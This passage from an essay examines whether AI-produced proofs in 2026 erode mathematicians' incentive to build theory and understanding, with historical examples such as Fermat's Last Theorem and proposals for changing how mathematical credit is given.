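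Weatherall and Wolfson also worry about AI systems that write definitions, conjectures and readable proofs. A system trained on what mathematicians find interesting today might not keep up as their interests change. Even if people kept it up to date, they say, it would produce theorems for the wrong reasons, because mathematical ideas should grow out of people's understanding of earlier ones. The first worry is practical and may be correct, but the second seems too strong. A definition that helps a mathematician see something new does so regardless of why it was written, just as Holmin's table is complete regardless of what led Claude to the theta lifts.

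### Against human understanding

Doron Zeilberger, a combinatorialist at Rutgers University, rejects the standard that these critics share. He lists his computer as a co-author under the name Shalosh B. Ekhad and has complained for decades about mathematicians' "human-centric bigotry". He thinks human brains can follow only a small and rather shallow part of mathematics, so people who insist on proofs they can understand confine themselves to it. In 1993 he predicted that mathematicians would come to accept theorems that are only very probably true, because complete certainty would cost too much. Formal proof has since made certainty easier to obtain than understanding.

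His own work gives the best argument for his position. Around 1990 he and Herbert Wilf developed a method by which a computer proves identities about sums. A simple example is that row n of Pascal's triangle adds up to 2ⁿ. Let F(n, k) be entry k of row n divided by 2ⁿ, so that the claim is that the F's in each row add up to 1. The program looks for a second formula G such that

F(n + 1, k) − F(n, k) = G(n, k + 1) − G(n, k).

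Here it finds that G(n, k) is minus entry k − 1 of row n, divided by 2ⁿ⁺¹. Row 2 is 1, 2, 1 and row 3 is 1, 3, 3, 1, so for n = 2 and k = 1 the left side is 3/8 − 2/4 = −1/8, and the right side is −2/8 + 1/8 = −1/8. If we add up the equation for all k, the G's cancel in pairs, so the F's have the same total in every row. In row 0 that total is 1.

A person can see this identity more easily, because each entry contributes to two entries in the row below. But the program proves many identities for which nobody has such a reason, and a user can check its formula for G without knowing where it came from. Zeilberger can fairly say that looking for the insight behind each one would be a waste of time.

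The example only partly supports Zeilberger, because people understand the method. They gave up understanding the individual proofs but gained one general idea, the cancelling pairs, which any student can learn and which others have extended to new kinds of sums. This idea is an excellent abstraction by Asvin G.'s tests. Zeilberger has shown that people do not need to understand every proof, but they would gain no such idea from a proof if they understood neither it nor the search that found it.

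### Where citation stops

Work since 20 November already shows where mathematicians need only the statement of the Riemann hypothesis and where they need the method of its proof. Cook (2026), in *Progress toward proving the Extended Riemann Hypothesis*, describes a progression of three hypotheses. The ordinary one concerns the zeta function, defined by the sum of 1/nˢ. The generalized one allows certain repeating patterns of numerators in place of the 1s. The extended one concerns number fields, each of which has its own version of the zeta function. A number field consists of all the numbers one can make by arithmetic from fractions and a root of some polynomial. Alpöge proved the first two hypotheses but only predicted that his method would work for the third.

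For some number fields, the extended hypothesis can be proved by citing the theorem. The zeta function of the field built from √5 is the Riemann zeta function multiplied by a function from the second rung, whose numerators repeat the pattern 1, −1, −1, 1, 0. A product is zero only where one of its factors is zero, so all the nontrivial zeros lie on the required line. The same argument works for any field built from square roots of whole numbers and does not involve theta lifts.

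The argument fails for the field built from a root of x³ − 4x − 1, because its zeta function does not split into factors from the second rung. Citing Alpöge's theorem doesn't help here, so someone has to return to his proof. *The Extended Riemann Hypothesis for Dedekind zeta functions of totally real fields* (Axiom Math, 2026) does this for every field whose polynomial has only real roots, including this one. Like the original, the new proof bounds a single determinant, built from repeated theta lifts, from above and below. The largest terms in the two bounds agree, which leaves the estimate for a sum over primes that the proof needs. To make the comparison work for the new fields, the paper uses different geometric objects, chosen separately for each field.

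The same paper also uses published results as black boxes. It takes three theorems on trust, one to evaluate the main term and two to control the error, and its Lean code covers only the deduction from them. It also cites a result by Dean Cureton and Jesse Thorner that excludes zeros with real part greater than 31/32. A new proof typically needs a method for its central step, but the other steps can rely on the statements of known theorems.

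The field built from the cube root of 2 lies outside both theorems because x³ − 2 has only one real root. Cureton and Thorner had already proved in October, in *A quasi-Riemann hypothesis for Dedekind zeta functions* (2026), that the zeta function of a field like this one has no zero with real part greater than 1 − 1/6000. They too needed a method, which they took from recent work on a conjecture of Emil Artin and adapted to all number fields.

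Artin's conjecture also shows how easily someone can misuse a black box. The decimal for 1/7 repeats after six digits, the most possible for 7, and the conjecture implies that infinitely many primes p have a decimal for 1/p that repeats only after p − 1 digits. Christopher Hooley proved this in 1967 assuming what many authors call the generalized Riemann hypothesis. Alpöge's theorem does not remove that assumption, because Hooley needed the hypothesis for fields that contain roots such as the cube root of 10. Someone who knew only the name of the hypothesis could easily think that it did.

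A theorem's statement is therefore enough when a later argument needs only a fact, such as a limit on an error, a guarantee that an algorithm is fast, or a complete list to check. People need the method when the next problem lies just outside the statement, as x³ − 4x − 1 did. They may also need the details of the proof to notice something like Solomon's impossible group, which no statement would have led them to.

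The number field papers also show that someone can reuse a method without fully understanding it. Axiom's AI system generated the October proofs. Hexagon, the website that hosts both papers, labels each "Human understanding: some parts". Machines can now extend one another's methods while people follow only part of the argument, so the spread of a machine's method to new problems is no longer good evidence that people have learned it.

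## Will people still build theory if machines solve the problems first?

People might build less theory even if every AI proof were short and readable. Mathematicians often invent concepts to get past an obstacle in a hard open problem, and they have less incentive to do so once a machine has solved it. This argument supports the fourth step of the claim about AI, that people stop building theory on their own.

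### What Fermat's Last Theorem led to

Around 1637 Pierre de Fermat claimed that xⁿ + yⁿ = zⁿ has no solutions in positive whole numbers when n is greater than 2. In 1847 Gabriel Lamé thought he had a proof. For an odd prime p, he split xᵖ + yᵖ into p factors using complex numbers whose pth power is 1. He assumed that if the factors have no common divisor and their product is a pth power, each factor is a pth power too. This is true of whole numbers. For example, 4 × 9 = 6², and 4 and 9 are both squares.

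The rule depends on unique factorisation, which Lamé's numbers do not always have. It also fails for numbers of the form a + b√−5, where 2 × (−2 + √−5) = (1 + √−5)², although 2 and −2 + √−5 share no factor and neither is a square. Ernst Kummer, who had noticed the problem with numbers like Lamé's in 1844, repaired the rule by adding "ideal numbers". Here he would add P and Q with P² = 2, Q² = −2 + √−5 and PQ = 1 + √−5, so both factors become squares. This let him prove Fermat's claim whenever p does not divide a certain class number, which covers every odd prime below 100 except 37, 59 and 67. Richard Dedekind later turned ideal numbers into ideals, the objects that Lasker's and Noether's theorems are about.

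The final proof used elliptic curves. For y² + y = x³ − x², the values of aₚ (p minus the number of solutions modulo p) at 2, 3 and 5 are −2, −1 and 1. The same numbers appear if we multiply out

q × (1 − q)²(1 − q²)²(1 − q³)²… × (1 − q¹¹)²(1 − q²²)²(1 − q³³)²…

The result begins q − 2q² − q³ + 2q⁴ + q⁵, so the coefficients of q², q³ and q⁵ are −2, −1 and 1. This product is a modular form. Work by Yutaka Taniyama and Goro Shimura in the 1950s and 1960s led to the conjecture that every elliptic curve with rational coefficients matches a modular form in this way.

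In the 1980s Gerhard Frey suggested that a counterexample to Fermat's Last Theorem, aᵖ + bᵖ = cᵖ, would give an elliptic curve, y² = x(x − aᵖ)(x + bᵖ), that could not match any modular form. Kenneth Ribet proved this in 1986. Andrew Wiles, who had wanted to prove Fermat's theorem since childhood, then set out to prove the conjecture that every elliptic curve with rational coefficients matches a modular form. After eight years, and with Richard Taylor's help at the end, he had proved enough of it to rule out Frey's curves. By 2001 Taylor and others had extended his method to prove the full conjecture, and number theorists have since used the method on many other problems.

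If a machine had proved Fermat's Last Theorem in 1840, Kummer would probably still have invented ideal numbers, because he cared more about finding general reciprocity laws. Taniyama and Shimura were not working on Fermat's problem when they developed their conjecture. But Wiles might never have tried to prove that conjecture, which most experts thought was out of reach. Fermat's problem therefore did less to create these ideas than popular accounts suggest, but it gave people a strong reason to develop them. Bessis quotes Thurston's similar view that the "real importance" of such theorems is how they challenge our understanding, rather than what they state.

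### The use of an unsolved problem

In *Care for a little more AI?*, the Fields medalist Hugo Duminil-Copin (2026) describes how much he gained from a problem he never solved. In percolation theory, each link of an infinite grid is open with probability p. Below a critical value of p, about 0.249 for the ordinary three-dimensional grid, the open links form only finite clusters, and above it there is an infinite one. The problem is to prove the conjecture that there is no infinite cluster at exactly the critical value.

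He met his main collaborator in percolation because both were trying to solve a simplified version of the conjecture. While working on an analogue for the Ising model, a simple model of a magnet, he and two colleagues revived a tool from the 1980s called the random-current representation. They proved the analogue, and the tool later helped solve many other problems. He also reused dozens of ideas from his failed attempts elsewhere. He is unusually successful, and many people's failed attempts lead nowhere, but if a machine had settled the conjecture early, he would have lost his reason to make those attempts.

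In April 2026 ChatGPT Pro proved another difficult result in percolation, and by August the Fields medallist expected an AI to prove the famous conjecture before a person did. After OpenAI's October release, he said it had "annihilated" his field and warned that it could discourage young scholars, according to IBTimes UK's *Fields Medallist Says OpenAI's 700 AI-Generated Maths Papers Have 'Annihilated' His Research* (2026). Klainerman reports that the medallist also worries that mathematicians will stop sharing ideas openly if companies can use them to claim results. The concepts his field already had, such as random currents, are still available, but he seems to mourn the loss of open problems that people could work on together.

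### When solutions stop being a good measure

Goodhart's law, as Tao applies it to mathematics, matters because solving problems used to be closely linked to the field's other goals. Someone who solved a hard problem often had to invent a technique, which other people then taught to students and explained in textbooks. A department could therefore hire whoever had solved the hardest problems and expect progress on the other goals too. 6 October 2026 may have been the most productive day in the history of mathematics if judged only by the number of open problems solved, but OpenAI's release trained no students.

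He gives two reasons to expect AI to break this link. Generative models are good at producing text that looks right whether or not it is, and AI companies have a financial interest in results they can advertise. The first reason hardly applies to formal proofs, since Lean checks the proof itself. But formal checking makes the second more important, because a company can now be certain that a solution is correct without anyone understanding it.

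Collas (2026), in *Fundamental Mathematics in the Age of AI*, argues that what machines now produce was always a residue of mathematical work, and that the field's economics led people to mistake it for the real product long before AI. Bessis gives an example from his own career that involved neither AI nor an unreadable proof. At his last invited conference talk, he announced a theorem on his final slide and hoped that some young mathematician would write it up as part of a broader theory. No one has, and he thinks that by claiming the result he had removed the incentive to do the work.

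AI could also discourage people from sharing new concepts. In the past, a mathematician who introduced a good definition could often get credit by using it to prove a theorem. Klainerman warns that others can now use AI to develop an idea from a lecture or a preliminary manuscript before its originator has time to. If credit still goes to whoever finishes first, mathematicians have a reason to keep promising definitions secret.

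In 2022 the number theorist Akshay Venkatesh imagined how a machine called Alephzero, which had taught itself the graduate textbooks overnight, would affect people. *The Siren Call of Silicon Leviathan* quotes his observation that machines and concepts "compete for a similar function". Someone with a powerful prover has less need for a concept that shortens the search for a proof. What mathematicians value could change too, because they admire some problems partly for being hard and would need other reasons to call a problem important if a machine could solve it in an afternoon. Venkatesh thought mathematicians might rewrite their language so thoroughly that today's mathematicians and those of the near future could hardly understand each other, but he did not predict the end of concepts.

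### The Fields medalists' declaration

On 11 September, three days after OpenAI announced its Navier–Stokes solution, Tao posted a declaration by 25 Fields medalists in *A Severe Misalignment of AI in Mathematics* (2026). They write that solving a famous problem used to be "a certain sign of new insights and interesting methods", which other mathematicians would discuss and simplify until students could learn them from a textbook. They call solving problems "only a tool and proxy" for understanding, and fear that producing true-or-false answers ever faster "could destroy fertile ground". They add that they often choose a student's problem for the skills it will teach.

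The signatories are Artur Avila, Manjul Bhargava, Caucher Birkar, Pierre Deligne, Yu Deng, Simon Donaldson, Hugo Duminil-Copin, Alessio Figalli, Martin Hairer, June Huh, Maxim Kontsevich, Elon Lindenstrauss, Pierre-Louis Lions, James Maynard, Curt McMullen, Shigefumi Mori, Ngô Bảo Châu, Andrei Okounkov, Peter Scholze, Stanislav Smirnov, Terence Tao, Maryna Viazovska, Cédric Villani, Wendelin Werner and Efim Zelmanov. About 8,000 people had endorsed the text by late September, according to Weinreich.

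They accept that AI could also speed up genuine understanding, and say the outcome will depend largely on the people who control AI. But they don't ask for any specific measure. They also don't name a field that stopped producing ideas after AI solved its problems, though in September it was too early for such a case to exist.

Timothy Nguyen, a mathematician at Google DeepMind, replied that the medalists' objections "will not age well". In Proofs and Prompts' *Two responses to “A Severe Misalignment of AI in Mathematics”* (2026), he argues that standards of understanding have changed before, and that it may take "a village of mathematicians" to interpret what an AI produces. This answers the complaint that no single person can follow such proofs, but it does not explain why anyone would choose to spend time interpreting them. Few young people took up that work for the classification of finite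 simple groups, one of Nguyen's examples, once it was officially finished.

### Learning by extending known work

Doctoral students could lose the most, because they have not yet learned to build theory. Students usually start by understanding and extending someone else's work, and Klainerman warns that AI can now do much of that for them. Weinreich gives an example from this summer. Ronnie Cheng had finished but not yet released a paper on matroids, a topic in combinatorics, when Cheng gave the same project to an AI system called Danus. Danus produced an equivalent proof without having seen Cheng's. Weinreich considers the paper typical of most mathematical research.

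Students could still work on such problems by hand, as they do with textbook exercises that have answers in the back. But a doctorate normally requires a new result, and it would be hard to spend a year on one that a machine could produce overnight. Klainerman suggests replacing written homework with oral examinations, but considers research training the more serious problem. Tao wants tight limits on AI in training young mathematicians.

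Teachers already report changes in their students. *AI, Mathematics, Education, and a public goods problem* (Ranade, 2026) describes a student who says they used to be very motivated but no longer feel like making any effort, because models can do everything from a prompt. Bessis cites Ashvin Swaminathan, a postdoctoral fellow at Harvard, who sees far fewer students in office hours and finds that students do very well on homework but much worse in exams. Bessis also writes that many younger mathematicians are joining AI companies. Weinreich reports that Tsimerman stopped taking graduate students because he did not know how to guarantee them a research career.

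These are anecdotes, and AI is not the only possible cause of such changes. A mathematics professor who commented on Bessis's essay says demand for college is falling mainly because there are fewer young people. Publication counts can also mislead, because a field can publish more while its members learn less. Weinreich says that tens of follow-up papers appeared within a week of the counterexample to the Jacobian conjecture, many written with a great deal of help from AI. Even from good figures on enrolment and hiring this autumn, we would learn little about theory, since students who start a doctorate now will typically finish around 2031.

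### Other reasons to build theory

Klainerman expects AI to leave mathematicians more time for concepts. If a machine gave him an interesting proof, he would look for its essential ideas and develop them into a broader theory, which is the part of mathematics he enjoys most. He quotes Grothendieck's image of theory as a rising sea that slowly surrounds a piece of land and finally covers it. Grothendieck built theory far beyond what any one problem required, although the Weil conjectures guided much of his work.

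A new proof of a known theorem can lead to new theory. Klainerman's best example is the uniformization theorem, which implies that every smooth closed surface can be given a geometry with the same curvature everywhere. This curvature is positive for a sphere, zero for a doughnut, and negative for a surface with two or more holes. The classical proof used complex analysis. A later proof uses a differential equation to find the right way to stretch the surface, and Klainerman considers it more revealing because it suggests what to try in higher dimensions. Richard Hamilton and Grigori Perelman took this approach much further in the work that proved the Poincaré conjecture.

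But Klainerman is an established professor who can choose to spend his time this way, and a postdoctoral researcher who needs a job may not be able to. Scholze's remark that nobody finds the right definitions by pure thought is also a reason for doubt. If concepts come from struggling with technical obstacles, people who hand that work to a machine may develop fewer concepts. The uniformization example is only a partial answer, because someone still had to work out the second proof.

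New problems will also keep appearing. Klainerman would like to know whether fluid flows stay smooth for all starting conditions outside a small exceptional set, and he thinks neither people nor AI can prove yet that they do. In Proofs and Prompts' *AI and Mathematics* (2026), András Juhász, who helped to define the natural slope of a knot, argues that we should preserve people's ability to understand mathematics, but not keep problems unsolved just to protect a familiar way of working. He is right that holding back solutions would be a strange way to protect understanding, but if machines solved the problems first, people would need another reason to do the hard work.

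Practical demand might give people a reason to keep building theory. Cohn (2026) argues in *The technical debt of AI-generated mathematics* that understanding and usefulness are inseparable, because people who lack crucial understanding can't work out what they need to know. If so, scientists and engineers would still have a use for theory even if machines readily supplied answers. AI companies might need it too. Peter Sarnak has proposed testing a prover on Ramanujan's conjecture, which Deligne's theorem implies, without giving it any existing theory, and he expects the prover to fail. But real systems can already use the theories people have built, so a company would have little reason to pay for new ones until those are no longer enough.

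### What the proposals would change

Tao wants mathematicians to give less credit for being first to prove something and more for exposition, refereeing and reworking proofs into standard theory. This would reward the work that a machine's solution leaves undone, including the write-up that nobody did for Bessis. It would do less for someone who starts a new theory with no solved problem behind it. Goodhart's law could undermine these incentives too, since AI can write expositions by the hundred. His rule that authors must be able to give an expert-level talk would help, because it tests the authors themselves.

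Weinreich would replace authorship with co-ownership. Anyone who showed an author's level of understanding of a paper could claim a share in it, even after publication, and journals would decide what counts as evidence of understanding. By that standard, Alpöge might not yet qualify as a co-owner of the whole Riemann proof. The proposal rewards understanding directly, but testing it would take a lot of time. Weinreich notes that explaining an entire paper in full detail can take a graduate course.

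He also wants mathematicians to refuse AI altogether. Departments would reserve some posts for people who do not use it and give papers written without it more weight in promotions. His essay led to the Association for Human Mathematics, which called on mathematicians to stop working with OpenAI after the October release, Lausson (2026) reports in *« Ce n'est pas une démonstration d'érudition, mais de force »* ("This is not a demonstration of scholarship, but of force"). Refusal would bring back some of the pressure to invent concepts, because people would have to get past obstacles themselves. But it can't reopen a problem that a machine has solved, and departments would struggle to check that a candidate had worked without AI.

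The most widely backed proposal, the *Leiden Declaration on Artificial Intelligence and Mathematics* (Alper, Barany and colleagues, 2026), says less about theory. Published on 2 June with the endorsement of the International Mathematical Union, it warns that AI may distort hiring and funding, and that people may choose research questions because machines can handle them rather than because they matter. Among other things, it asks mathematicians to disclose their tools and credit earlier work, and asks professional organisations to insist on peer review and support research laboratories independent of industry. It also suggests that rules might require a human description of the central arguments in an automated proof. These measures would make it easier to learn from machine proofs and would protect the people whose ideas went into them, but they would not increase the rewards for producing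 a new definition.

Bessis wants the profession to stop rewarding only theorems and to tell the public that its purpose is understanding. He also proposes a ten-level scale for mathematical AI, like the one for self-driving cars, on which a machine that solves every test problem might still reach only level 3. His proposal is the only one that directly addresses how concepts are rewarded, but he admits that judging them is subjective. Rewarding theorems helped protect mathematics from favouritism, because a committee could agree on whether someone had proved a conjecture. Committees have sometimes rewarded theory as well, as when Grothendieck and Scholze won Fields Medals largely for theories they built. But those theories had already helped people prove theorems by then, whereas a young researcher with a promising definition usually needs a job before anyone knows what it is good for.
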